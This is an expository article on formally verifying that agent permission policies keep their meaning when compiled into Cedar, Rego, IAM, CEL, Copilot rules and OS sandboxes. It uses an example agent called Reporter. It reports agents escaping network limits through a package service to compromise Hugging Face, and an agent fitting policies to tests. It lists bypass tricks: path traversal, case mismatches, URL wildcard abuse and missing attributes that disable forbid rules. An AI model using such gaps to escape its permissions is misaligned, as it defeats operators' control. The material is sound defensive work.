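# Formally verifying that compiled AI agent permission policies mean what their authors intend

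## Agent permission policies and how they are enforced

A permission policy for an AI agent is a set of rules stating which actions the agent may take, on what, and under which conditions. Its author usually writes it once, in plain English or a policy language. This version is the source policy. Engineers or their software then translate it into the rule languages of the systems that can stop an action, such as a gateway in front of the agent's tools, a cloud provider's access service, a network proxy or the operating system. Each translation is a compiled policy. Formal verification uses automated reasoning to prove that, for every possible request, the compiled policies allow only what the source policy allows.

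Access rules for people and ordinary programs raise the same problem, but agents make it harder to manage by hand. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a user typically gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the steps. An agent asked for a report could produce it by processing the records locally or by sending them to a hosted service, which would disclose them to another company. Since the policy's author cannot list the steps in advance, the rules have to be right even for steps the author did not foresee.

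### Agents and tool calls

Willison (2025) crowdsourced 211 definitions of "agent" and, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message itself, but it can produce text requesting such an action. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or meets another stopping condition. An agent can change the world only through tools, because running the model alone does nothing, as Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), notes in *Agent Safety is a Box*.

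A tool is a function that some piece of software offers to the model: search a database, issue a refund, send mail. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard message format. A server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. To use one, the agent's side sends a message naming the tool and filling in the arguments. Leaving out some metadata, a call to read a file looks like this:

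```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/reports/q1" }
  }
}
```

That message, the tool call, is the natural place to put a check because it expresses the agent's intention as a few fields of data that a simple program can compare with a rule.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Putting the rules in the model's instructions instead would not guarantee that the model follows them, because it chooses its tool calls based on everything in its context, including web pages, emails and files from strangers. An attacker can plant instructions in that content, a technique called prompt injection. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* adds that models do not reliably distinguish commands from data and can also propose harmful actions by mistake.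 It advises engineers to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, takes the same position. It compares the model to a program running under an operating system, whose kernel has to handle any request safely, even from a hostile program. In the paper's view, the security argument should not change when someone swaps in a different model, and the guarantee should hold whether a forbidden action stems from an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal. The paper objects to relying on the model's good behavior alone, though it acknowledges that training and filtering can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make the agent somewhat less useful.

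The other alternatives also have drawbacks. A hard-coded workflow is predictable but lacks the flexibility people want from an agent. AWS warns that asking a person to confirm every action can lead to approval fatigue. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust, but auditors have to look for the rules across many codebases.

Unlike any of these, an outside check lets one work out the limits of what an agent can do. Brooker observes that if a gateway allows at most one refund per order, and no refund above the purchase price, one can calculate exactly how much the agent could refund without knowing anything about the latest prompt injection. An enforcement point is the place where such a rule blocks or allows a request.

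### The Reporter policy

A small example will serve from here on. An agent called Reporter works under this source policy:

1. Reporter may read files under /reports/.
2. Nobody may read files under /reports/payroll/.
3. Reporter may send mail to addresses ending in @example.com.
4. Refuse everything else.

Five requests, all from Reporter, are enough to exercise it.

| Request | Decision | Why |
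|---|---|---|
| read /reports/q1 | allow | line 1 |
| read /reports/payroll/may | refuse | line 2 defeats line 1 |
| read /etc/passwd | refuse | only line 4 applies |
| mail alice@example.com | allow | line 3 |
| mail bob@other.com | refuse | only line 4 applies |

The source policy allows two of the five requests. Both a permission and a prohibition match the payroll request, and the policy's author intends the prohibition to win regardless of the order of the lines, a convention called deny-overrides. No permission matches /etc/passwd (the list of user accounts on a Unix machine) or Bob's address, so the policy relies on default-deny, under which a request that no rule mentions fails. A translator could copy every line faithfully into a language with other conventions and still get the wrong answer on these three requests.

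### One request, there and back

Say a user asks Reporter to summarize the first quarter. The harness has already fetched the list of tools and shown it to the model. The model produces a call to read_file with the path /reports/q1, and the harness sends it as the message above.

The message passes through a gateway before it reaches the file server. In the arrangement that Brooker describes, the agent cannot bypass the gateway, because its environment blocks network packets to any other destination. The gateway translates the message into a request in the policy's terms, specifying who is asking, which action they want to take, on which resource, and in what context. Reporter's identity is more trustworthy than the path, because the identity comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, while the path comes from the model's output and could be anything.

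A policy engine evaluates the request and returns "allow". The gateway forwards the call, and the server reads the file and returns the text through the gateway to the harness, which adds it to the conversation. If the path had been /reports/payroll/may, the engine would have returned "deny", the file server would never have received the call, and the agent would have received an error. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* documents an agent sandbox whose network proxy answers a blocked web request with the status code 403 and a description of the violation. The model can read that error and try something else, so blocking one route does little if another stays open.

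### The languages an agent may meet

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for exactly this sort of decision. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe policies that each permit or forbid some combination of principal (who asks), action and resource, with optional conditions. Cedar has both of the conventions that Reporter's author relies on, so the policy carries over almost line by line:

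```
permit (principal == Agent::"Reporter",
        action == Action::"ReadFile", resource)
when { context.input.path like "/reports/*" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"ReadFile", resource)
when { context.input.path like "/reports/payroll/*" };

permit (principal == Agent::"Reporter",
        action == Action::"SendMail", resource)
when { context.input.to like "*@example.com" };
```

Line 4 needs no counterpart, since Cedar refuses whatever no policy permits.

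Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose engine used for services, deployment pipelines and gateways. A Rego rule accepts any structured data as input and can return any structured data, not just yes or no. When nothing matches, the result is "undefined", not false, so an author who wants a refusal in that case has to write a default.

AWS IAM policies govern requests to Amazon's cloud services through Allow and Deny statements. AWS refuses requests by default, and any matching Deny statement overrides every Allow (AWS, 2025). The default refusal does not apply to the account's root user. A single request can fall under several policies, attached to the organization, the resource, the identity or the session.

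The Common Expression Language (CEL) is a smaller language. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) presents it as a way to embed short conditions in other systems, such as a limit of five copies of a service in Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. An expression can evaluate to true, false, error or unknown, and the surrounding system must define what each result permits.

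Each network rule in NVIDIA's sandbox gives a destination host, a port and the program that may connect, and the proxy refuses any connection that matches no rule. Many firewalls instead check their rules in order and apply the first that matches.

Operating-system sandbox rules apply to running programs and cannot refer to tools. The Linux kernel's Landlock rules grant a set of processes rights to files beneath a given directory or to a given network port. A separate mechanism, seccomp, restricts which requests a program may make to the kernel.

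### Why one policy ends up in several of them

No enforcement point covers everything an agent can do. A gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. If Reporter also has a tool for running shell commands, it can print /reports/payroll/may without calling read_file, and only the operating system's kernel can block the read. The kernel can protect the payroll directory, but its rules have no field for an email's recipient.

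A network proxy falls somewhere between, depending on how much of the traffic it reads. At its simplest, NVIDIA's proxy checks the host, port and program, then relays the bytes without reading them. It can allow or block the mail server, but it can't distinguish an email to Alice from one to Bob. A proxy may get a little more information from tool calls, because the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) puts the tool's name in a header outside the message body and lets servers mark individual arguments to be copied into headers too. Unless the server marks the recipient argument, a proxy that reads only headers can distinguish a send call from a read call but still can't identify the recipient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between the terms of a policy and the terms available where it can be enforced.

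Different mechanisms therefore enforce different parts of the author's four lines. NVIDIA's sandbox is a simple example. The operator follows NVIDIA's documentation to write a single policy file with sections for files, processes and network connections. Landlock enforces the file rules, seccomp helps to restrict processes, and a proxy uses Open Policy Agent to decide which connections to allow. If the reports are in Amazon's storage, an IAM policy is also needed, because Amazon's services don't evaluate permissions written in any other language.

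A universal policy language seems unlikely to remove the need for translation, because the designers of existing languages wanted different things. Cutler and colleagues argue that making a language more expressive makes it harder to keep it fast, safe and easy to analyze. On three example applications, they measured Cedar as 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, though Rego can express more. They designed Cedar themselves, so its advantage may be smaller on other workloads. Google promotes CEL as a way for users to extend the systems they have without adopting a new one.

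### The argument under test

Anyone who counts on compiled policies to confine an agent is relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The source policy matches what its author wants.
2. Each compiled policy allows no more than the source policy.
3. The translator and the checker that established this are right.
4. Every action passes an enforcement point, which works from a correct description of it.

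Therefore the agent can do only what the author wants.

The conclusion follows if all four hold. They need very different kinds of support, though, and formal proof bears most directly on the second.

If a colleague saves a salary table as /reports/q1-salaries, the source policy and every faithful translation of it allow Reporter to read the table, even though the policy's author would have refused if asked. Such a request is an unintended grant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats whether a policy captures its author's intent as an open research problem, which enforcement does not settle.

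Zhou and Zhang give an example for the translation step that is close to Reporter's. A user lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice, and the structured policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. Each component works correctly, but the restriction is lost between them, so the mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver anything to Bob.

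Premise 2 requires only that the compiled policy allow no more than the source, not that it allow exactly the same actions. A compiled policy that refuses mail to Alice stops Reporter from doing its work, but the conclusion still holds. If an action has to go through two enforcement points, only one of them needs to be strict. The author can rely on this only after establishing which actions go through which points, and the shell command that prints the payroll file goes through just one.

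Software produces the proof that premise 2 holds, and it may interpret a policy differently from the system that enforces it. Suppose the translator and the checker both treat the pattern `*@example.com` as matching any address that contains `@example.com`, but the mail gateway's engine interprets it differently. The check would succeed without establishing anything about the gateway. Premise 3 is meant to rule out this mismatch.

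The last premise concerns the system around the rules, and it can fail in mundane ways. When NVIDIA's proxy inspects individual web requests, by default it logs violations but still forwards the traffic, so an operator can install a correct rule that blocks nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes a more serious failure at OpenAI. Agents in internal training and evaluation runs had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside connections on their behalf. They used this service to get around the network restrictions and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

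The effect mapping, which links concrete actions to the terms of the policy, can misdescribe even an action that passes the check. The path /reports/../etc/passwd begins with /reports/, so the Cedar policy above permits it, but on most systems the two dots mean "go up one directory" and the file that opens is /etc/passwd. Unless the gateway resolves the path before submitting it for a decision, Reporter is granted the third of the five requests after all.

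## When two policies mean the same thing

Checking that a compiled policy allows no more than its source requires a definition of what a policy means. The usual definition ignores the wording and looks only at the decisions. A policy's meaning is its allowed set: all the requests that it permits. If R is the set of possible requests and P is a policy, then

⟦P⟧ = { r ∈ R : P allows r }

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in a system that has a language model write Cedar policies from plain-English requirements and then checks the result. It takes R from the schema, a file that declares which kinds of principals, actions, resources and attributes exist, so a comparison covers only the requests that the schema can describe. If Reporter's schema has no action for deleting a file, two policies can be found to have the same meaning without anyone having considered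 deletion.

### How two policies can compare

A compiled policy C is equivalent to a source policy S if they allow the same requests, written ⟦C⟧ = ⟦S⟧. C is included in S if S allows every request that C allows, written ⟦C⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧. The two are incomparable if each allows some request that the other refuses.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that classifies a new set of Cedar policies as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. It gives a separate result for each action and each type of principal and resource, so an engineer can see that a change loosened the mail rules and left the file rules unchanged.

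Here are three faulty translations of the Reporter policy. The first drops the limit on mail recipients, the second drops the mail rule, and the third drops the mail rule and also opens the payroll directory.

| Request | Source | No recipient limit | No mail rule | No mail rule, payroll open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read /reports/q1 | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| read /reports/payroll/may | refuse | refuse | refuse | allow |
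| read /etc/passwd | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| mail alice@example.com | allow | allow | refuse | refuse |
| mail bob@other.com | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse |
| Requests allowed | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Compared with the source | | too wide | too narrow | incomparable |

The third translation errs in both directions, though it allows exactly as many of the five requests as the source does.

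A single request can disprove that a translation allows only what its source allows, as the mail to Bob does for the first translation. Proving it for the second translation requires an argument that covers every possible request. The argument is short here because removing a permit rule can never make Cedar allow a request it refused before. Removing a condition from a permit rule can only add to the requests Cedar allows. Both effects are reversed for forbid rules.

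### Passing tests and similar wording

Suppose a fourth translation forbids only the file /reports/payroll/may, not the whole payroll directory. It gives the right answer on all five requests, but it also lets Reporter read /reports/payroll/june.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces a verifier for CEL, has an example where the fault is a pair of missing parentheses. A rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an AI agent tidies it up:

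```
(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)

is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the second version allows port 443 everywhere. The two versions agree on production requests to ports 80, 443 and 22, and on a non-production request to port 80, so a reasonable test suite made up of those four requests would miss the difference. They differ only on port 443 outside production, and the verifier returns that case as its counterexample. With parentheses around the two port conditions, the verifier confirms that the rules are equivalent. Google is concerned that an agent may fit a policy to the tests it can see, and passing those tests would then be weak evidence about any other request.

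A human reviewer can also mistake two different policies for the same one. In an AWS example, a photo-sharing policy has a single rule that lets users view and comment on photos they own and on any PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. An engineer splits it into three rules: owners may view and comment on their photos, anyone may view and comment on PNG and JPEG files, and nobody may do either with private files. Because a Cedar forbid rule overrides every permit rule, owners lose access to their own private photos, and the tool reports the new version as less permissive. Moving the privacy condition into the second permit rule fixes this, and the tool then proves the two-rule version equivalent to the original.

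Even identical text guarantees nothing if a second engine interprets `*@example.com` differently.

### Which direction to check

To show that a compiled policy confines an agent, we only need to prove ⟦C⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, the security direction. For the policy to be useful, the reverse, ⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦C⟧, must also hold, so that the agent can do everything the policy's author meant it to do. A policy that refuses every request passes the security check but is worthless, so in practice engineers want some assurance in both directions.

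*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, AWS's analyzer for IAM policies, whose basic operation is the one-way comparison. A user states a requirement as a second policy, which serves as an upper or lower bound on the policy being tested. In the paper's example, students should be able to read an exam, and teaching assistants should be able to read both the exam and the answers. The policy on the folder allows everyone to read everything in it and then denies students the answers. This grants all the access the course needs, but it also lets students read the class roster and lets anyone who is neither a student nor an assistant, in effect the public, read the answers.

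Vatsa and colleagues use both bounds at once. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that it must not exceed. The written requirements don't settle whether to allow requests between the two. If the requirements list every permitted case, floor and ceiling coincide and the check tests for equivalence. A failed check also shows the model whether to tighten the policy because it exceeds a ceiling or loosen it because it misses part of a floor. A weaker usefulness requirement is that the policy must allow at least one request from a given set. This requirement rules out policies that make a whole task impossible but doesn't dictate how the agent performs the task.

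Vatsa and colleagues tested their system for full equivalence, a demanding standard, on 200 cases. Each case had a reference policy, and a generated policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests. The system produced a correct policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote policies directly, without the checks. The measure doesn't distinguish a policy that leaks data from one that is slightly too strict, so it doesn't show how many of the failures were dangerous.

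Equivalence is the right test when nobody intends to change a policy's behavior, as when an engineer reorganizes a live policy or an AI agent rewrites it. It also suits moving a complete policy from one general-purpose engine to another, where any difference is probably a mistake. It makes less sense when the enforcement language cannot express the source policy. For example, the simple network proxy can only allow or block all of Reporter's mail, and neither is equivalent to the author's third line.

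### Policies in different vocabularies

So far both policies have described requests in the same terms, but compiled policies often use different ones. A request to the gateway specifies a ReadFile action and a path, while a request to Amazon's storage service specifies a GetObject operation and the name of a stored object. The two allowed sets therefore contain different kinds of requests, and the effect mapping must translate between them before we can check whether one set lies inside the other.

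Zhou and Zhang's condition for a faithful implementation has the mapping built in:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

It is easiest to read from the inside out, with their summary for Alice as the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| P | the approved policy | "send this summary to Alice" |
| M(P) | the credentials and rules that implement P | a credential with a general right to send mail |
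| E(M(P)) | every effect that those controls allow | delivery of any message to any address |
| α | the mapping from concrete effects to the policy's terms | turns a delivery into an operation, its content and its recipient |
| ⟦P⟧ | the effects that the policy permits, in its own terms | one item: send, the summary, Alice |

The credential allows the summary to be delivered to Bob. The mapping turns that delivery into "send, the summary, Bob", which is not in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. Sending Alice a different document also violates the condition. Zhou and Zhang write that to restore the missing restrictions, either the mail service has to check the content and recipient, or something else has to check them before the request arrives.

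If both policies use the same vocabulary, α is unnecessary and the condition reduces to ordinary inclusion. The condition covers only security, as ordinary inclusion does, so an implementation that blocks all mail satisfies it. Zhou and Zhang accept this as a loss of useful work rather than a breach.

They give three requirements for checking the condition mechanically. One is that the policy and the descriptions of each tool's capabilities are written in a logic in which a program can always reach an answer. They suggest Datalog, a simple rule language, or conditions over a finite range of values.

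The mapping α must also err on the side of including too much. Suppose /reports/latest is a link that points to a different file each month. α has to treat a read of that path as a read of every file the link might reach. If one of them is a payroll file, the check fails, even if the link never points there in practice. This is a false alarm, but leaving out a possible target could let a real violation pass. Keeping the mapping accurate as the real tool changes is a separate problem.

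The remaining requirement is that the agent cannot bypass the controls. E(M(P)) does not include anything Reporter does through an unsupervised shell, so the proof would not cover those actions.

Some policies also can't be defined over single requests. Under a limit of one refund per order, a first refund is acceptable and an identical second one is not, so no set of individual refunds can express the rule. For policies about the sequence of actions or running totals, Zhou and Zhang let ⟦P⟧ and α range over execution histories. The set then includes the history with one refund for an order and excludes the history with two. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem with delegation. A user authorizes the purchase of one item, the agent passes the task to two others with a limit of one each, and together they buy two, even though each purchase is within its limit.

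### Errors and missing attributes

An engine sometimes fails to evaluate a rule, for instance because the rule reads a field that the request lacks. The definition of the allowed set still applies, because a request belongs to the set if the enforcement point lets it through, whatever happened during evaluation. But a checker then has to model how each engine handles errors, which varies between engines.

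According to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a paper on proving Cedar's analysis tools correct, Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule and no forbid rule evaluates to true. An error does not count as true, so Cedar skips any rule that produces one and decides, according to a comment in its source code, "as if the erroring policy did not exist." This is cautious when the skipped rule is a permit, but incautious when it is a forbid, because the prohibition disappears.

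XACML, an older standard policy language, handles the same situation differently. Hughes and Bultan (2008), in *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver*, list its four possible results: Permit, Deny, Not Applicable and Indeterminate, which covers errors. When XACML combines whole policies under deny-overrides, it turns Indeterminate into Deny, but the treatment is more complicated when it combines individual rules. If an engineer moves a prohibition from XACML to Cedar and keeps deny-overrides, an error that used to block a request could therefore let it through.

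A missing attribute can trigger such an error. The blog One Cloud Please discusses a Cedar policy that permits everything and then forbids any request that did not come through the administrators' network. The field recording the network is optional. If a request omits it, the forbid rule fails when it reads the field, Cedar skips the rule, and the broad permit rule applies. The blog's fix is to check first that the field is present, so a request without it is refused. The blog also suggests that developers could override any allow decision that comes with an error. Cedar's optional validator catches the original mistake too, because it rejects a rule that reads an optional attribute without checking for it.

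Reporter's Cedar policy avoids this problem partly by luck. Its permit and forbid rules for files both read the path, so both fail when a read request has no path, and Cedar denies the request by default. If the forbid rule relied on an optional "confidential" label instead, a payroll file without the label would be readable.

IAM can reach the same outcome without an error. In the formal model of Backes and colleagues, a condition such as StringEquals holds only if its key is present in the request, so a Deny statement with that condition does not match when the key is missing.

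Two Cedar policies can allow the same requests even though one raises errors on requests that the other evaluates without error. This difference can matter when someone compiles them for an engine that handles errors differently. Vatsa and colleagues run a separate check that a policy never raises an error. Cedar's documentation describes an analysis of this kind whose yes and no answers are both guaranteed to be correct if the data is well formed, with no references to missing entities and a consistent hierarchy of groups.

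That proviso also limits what belongs in R. Torlak explains that without it, data with missing entities would produce counterexamples to nearly every interesting property. Excluding such data is sensible, but the proof then depends on the gateway supplying complete data with every request. Requests that lack optional attributes should stay in R, because otherwise the checker would never try the request that omits the network field.

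### Several enforcers

If a request has to pass two enforcement points in series, both must allow it, so the combined allowed set is the intersection of their allowed sets. If the agent can choose between two routes to the same effect, permission on either route is enough, so the combined set is the union. The two cases therefore create different proof obligations for two enforcers A and B and a source policy S.

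| | In series | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Combined allowed set | A ∩ B | A ∪ B |
| Security: stay within S | enough if one does | both must |
| Usefulness: allow all of S | both must | enough if one does |

Compiled policies can together stay within the source policy even when each one alone is wider. Suppose the gateway limits mail recipients but accepts any file path, while the operating-system sandbox limits file paths but can't check recipients. Each alone allows more than the Reporter policy, but together they can stay within it if every file read passes through both and all mail passes through the gateway. A tool that compared each compiled policy with the source separately would report two violations even when the system confines the agent correctly. Checking the combined policies avoids these false reports, but requires a reliable account of which actions pass through which enforcement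 points.

AWS uses both arrangements for a single request. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, within one account the permissions attached to an identity and those attached to a resource add up, so either can grant access. Permissions boundaries, which cap what an identity can do, and organization-wide control policies work by intersection. An explicit Deny in any of these policies overrides any Allow. For some types of principal, though, an Allow on the resource takes effect even if the boundary does not allow the action, as long as nothing explicitly denies it. A checker therefore has to model the actual decision procedure, because a diagram of boxes in series and in parallel would get these exceptions wrong.

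Explicit denials also show that the allowed set doesn't fully define what a policy means. Suppose one identity policy allows Reporter to read /reports/q1, and another allows the same file but explicitly denies /reports/payroll/. By themselves, the two are equivalent because both allow only that file. But if a policy attached to the storage lets Reporter read everything in it, Reporter can read the payroll files under the first identity policy but not the second.

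Two policies can allow the same requests and still behave differently as parts of a larger system. An engineer who wants to swap one for the other in any combination of policies must also show that they explicitly deny the same requests. Hughes and Bultan's model distinguishes the four XACML results, which preserves the information needed to check this. It is simpler to compare complete systems, where every request has a final decision.

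### When the answer is "ask the user"

Some agent systems have a third outcome besides allow and deny. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes policies in which users set reusable decisions to allow, ask or deny, and a single allowed set cannot represent "ask."

One remedy is to keep two sets for each policy, the requests it allows outright and the requests it allows either outright or after approval. A compiled policy is no looser than its source if each of its sets is contained in the source's matching set. Suppose Reporter's author requires the user's approval for mail to outside addresses. An enforcement language that can only allow or refuse can't reproduce this. If the translator turns "ask" into "allow", mail to Bob enters the compiled policy's first set and the check fails. If it turns "ask" into "refuse", the check passes, but Bob gets no mail even when the user wants to send it. A translation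 that asks about every email to Alice also passes, but the prompts take some of the user's attention, and with enough of them the user may start approving automatically.

Alternatively, the approval can become part of the request. An email to Bob with a record of the user's consent and the same email without one are two different requests, and each gets a plain yes or no. This works only if the record identifies what the user approved. With a bare "approved" flag, consent to one email could authorize another, which repeats the fault in the mail credential. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties each approval to a standardized description of the operation. A custodian holds the service credentials and executes only the operation that matches the description.

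## How translation between policy languages changes meaning

A translator can copy every rule correctly and still produce a policy that allows different requests, because part of a policy's meaning comes from the engine that evaluates it. Engines differ in how they handle a request that no rule matches, which rule takes precedence when two match, how they compare strings, and how they treat missing data. Some cannot express certain rules, and some discard settings without warning.

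### Defaults

Suppose a translator moves Reporter's three Cedar rules to an engine that also uses deny-overrides but allows whatever no rule mentions.

```
Cedar:   no rule matches "read /etc/passwd", so refuse
Target:  no rule matches "read /etc/passwd", so allow
```

The target allows four of the five test requests. The payroll file stays blocked because it is the only one with a prohibition. The two permissions no longer affect any decision.

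The author's fourth line, "refuse everything else", has gone missing because Cedar needed no counterpart for it. Adding it to the target as an ordinary rule makes matters worse: under deny-overrides, a rule that refuses everything defeats every permission, and Reporter can do nothing. If the target has a setting for the default, the translator should change that. In Rego, it is the line `default allow := false`. Otherwise the translator has to prohibit everything outside the permissions:

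```
refuse all but: Reporter reads under /reports/, or mails *@example.com
refuse reads under /reports/payroll/
```

With these two prohibitions the target allows exactly the two requests that the source policy allows.

An author can also write policies that reverse a language's default. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) govern a medical-records agent with Cedar policies that include a rule named `default_allow`. Cedar still refuses any request that no permit rule matches, but a broad permit rule leaves few such requests, so most refusals come from the prohibitions. A reader can therefore infer little about how strict these policies are from the fact that Cedar denies by default.

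A third possible default is to ask the user. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* documents the rules that a company can impose on Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Once a managed source defines any permission rule, Copilot asks the user to approve any supported operation that no rule matches. If a translator moved Reporter's rules to Copilot without an explicit prohibition, Copilot would ask the user before reading /etc/passwd.

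### Order and precedence

Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches. If a translator copies the Reporter policy into such a list in its written order, the first two lines are:

```
1. allow Reporter to read under /reports/
2. refuse anyone who reads under /reports/payroll/
```

A request from Reporter for /reports/payroll/may matches line 1, and the engine stops there. The table shows this error next to the one from the previous example.

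| Request | Source | First-match, written order | Deny-overrides, default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| read /reports/q1 | allow | allow | allow |
| read /reports/payroll/may | refuse | **allow** | refuse |
| read /etc/passwd | refuse | refuse | **allow** |
| mail alice@example.com | allow | allow | allow |
| mail bob@other.com | refuse | refuse | **allow** |
| Requests allowed | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Swapping lines 1 and 2 corrects the first-match version. More generally, a translator can list all the prohibitions, then all the permissions, then a final rule that refuses everything else. The first matching rule then refuses any request that matches a prohibition, allows any other request that matches a permission, and refuses the rest. Deny-overrides with default-deny gives the same decisions, as long as each rule's condition has the same meaning in both languages.

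Going the other way takes more work, because a permission that stands above a prohibition in a first-match list is an exception to it:

```
1. allow Reporter to read /reports/payroll/summary
2. refuse anyone who reads under /reports/payroll/
```

Under deny-overrides, line 2 would take precedence and Reporter could not read the summary. The translator has to add an exception to the prohibition, so that it refuses reads under /reports/payroll/ unless Reporter is reading the summary. In a long list, each prohibition may need an exception for every permission above it, which is one reason translators between firewall languages have to do more than change the syntax.

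Copilot merges permission rules and team settings differently, so a translator that used one merging rule for both would get one of them wrong. When several managed sources define permission rules, an operation runs without a prompt only if every allow list includes it, and a deny rule in any source blocks it. If a user belongs to more than one team, Copilot takes the least restrictive value for each key in the teams' settings, then applies the result beneath the company-wide file (GitHub, 2026). Tightening one team's settings therefore doesn't tighten them for a member who also belongs to a laxer team.

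### Patterns, letter case and paths

The same path can refer to different folders in two policy languages. In Copilot's file rules, one slash at the start of a path means the root of the workspace (the project folder the agent is working in), and two slashes mean the root of the file system.

```
Cedar:    path like "/reports/*"   (the machine's /reports folder)
Copilot:  Read(/reports/**)        (a reports folder in the workspace)
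```

The correct Copilot rule is `Read(//reports/**)`. If the translator gets the permission right but makes this mistake in the payroll prohibition, the permission still covers the real payroll folder, and Copilot lets Reporter read it without a prompt.

The star itself varies. In Cedar it matches any run of characters, including slashes. In many file-pattern languages a single star stops at the next slash and a double star carries on, so a translator that uses one of each leaves a gap:

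```
allow   /reports/**          matches /reports/payroll/2026/may
refuse  /reports/payroll/*   does not match it
```

Web addresses give an attacker more room. Copilot lets a company list the tool servers that its agents may use, with stars in the addresses, and prevents a star in the host name from matching past the slash where the path begins. Cedar's `like` operator has no such restriction, so it would accept this address, which belongs to evil.test:

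```
pattern:  https://*.internal.example.com/*
address:  https://evil.test/a.internal.example.com/x
```

Before Copilot compares an address with a pattern, it puts both into a standard form. It changes the host to lowercase, decodes any percent-encoded characters in it, so that `%65vil` becomes `evil`, and removes the default port. A policy compiled for another engine needs the same conversion, or that engine will treat two spellings of one address as different addresses.

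Letter case causes a similar problem with files:

```
rule:     refuse reads under /reports/payroll/
request:  read /reports/Payroll/may
```

Windows and macOS usually ignore case in file names, so this request opens the payroll file. Cedar compares strings case-sensitively, so the prohibition doesn't match the request. The permission for `/reports/*` does match, and Reporter reads the salaries. Case rules can differ even within one product. For example, Copilot ignores case in host names and PowerShell commands but not in the server names on its allow list.

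If a translated pattern matches too little, it makes a permission stricter but lets a prohibition miss actions it should block. If it matches too much, the effects are reversed, so neither error is safe across a policy that contains both permissions and prohibitions. GitHub documents a harmless case in Copilot's sandbox, which limits the files and network connections available to the agent's commands. The sandbox compares a company's list of readable folders with the user's own list by exact text. If the company lists /reports and the user lists /reports/q1, the sandbox ignores the user's entry even though it lies inside the permitted folder, so the user loses some access and nobody gains any.

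### Missing attributes and errors

As the Cedar and XACML examples showed, engines disagree about a rule that they cannot evaluate. The disagreement can turn on how an author phrases a negative. Suppose Reporter's author adds a prohibition on reading any file whose label is not "public". Rego has two natural ways to write it:

```
deny if input.label != "public"
deny if not input.label == "public"
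```

For every file that has a label, the two rules agree. If the label is missing, the comparison in the first rule is undefined, so the rule does not apply. In the second, `not` turns the undefined comparison into true, and the rule blocks the read. Cedar and IAM split in the same way:

| Prohibition | Effect when the label is missing |
|---|---|
| Rego, `!=` | does not apply |
| Rego, `not ... ==` | blocks the read |
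| Cedar, `!=` | raises an error, and Cedar skips the rule |
| IAM, `StringNotEquals` | blocks the read |

An engineer who translates the IAM condition into Cedar with the obvious operator therefore drops the protection for every unlabeled file. In Cedar, the condition has to cover the missing label explicitly:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ReadFile", resource)
when { !(context has label) || context.label != "public" };
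```

Mondl and colleagues built their system to block the agent's action if the policy engine or the code around it encounters an error. This handles a crash, but it does not enforce a prohibition that Cedar skips, unless the code around the engine also refuses any "allow" that comes with an error.

### Rules the target cannot express

Sometimes the target language cannot express the rule. Kubernetes, for example, runs programs in containers, and one unit of work can have several containers.

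```
source:  every container's image comes from an allowed repository
target:  field "image" starts with "registry.example.com/"
```

The target rule compares one field with one value, but the request holds a list of containers.

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) measured how often this obstacle arises. Brain API is a prototype that chooses among possible ways to carry out an agent's task and filters out those that break a policy. Its original rules could only compare one field with one value, under at most one extra condition. Chernov tried to express 49 policies from the library of Gatekeeper, a tool that uses Open Policy Agent to decide what may run on a Kubernetes cluster. The original rules could express 3 of them. Forty-five of the 49 policies make a statement about all or some members of a list.

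Chernov then added tests for list membership, tests for text that does not match a pattern, and bounded quantification, which lets a rule apply to "all" or "any" of the items in a given list. These additions raised the count to 28 of 49 policies. The other 21 need features Chernov left out, such as counting, arithmetic and general regular expressions.

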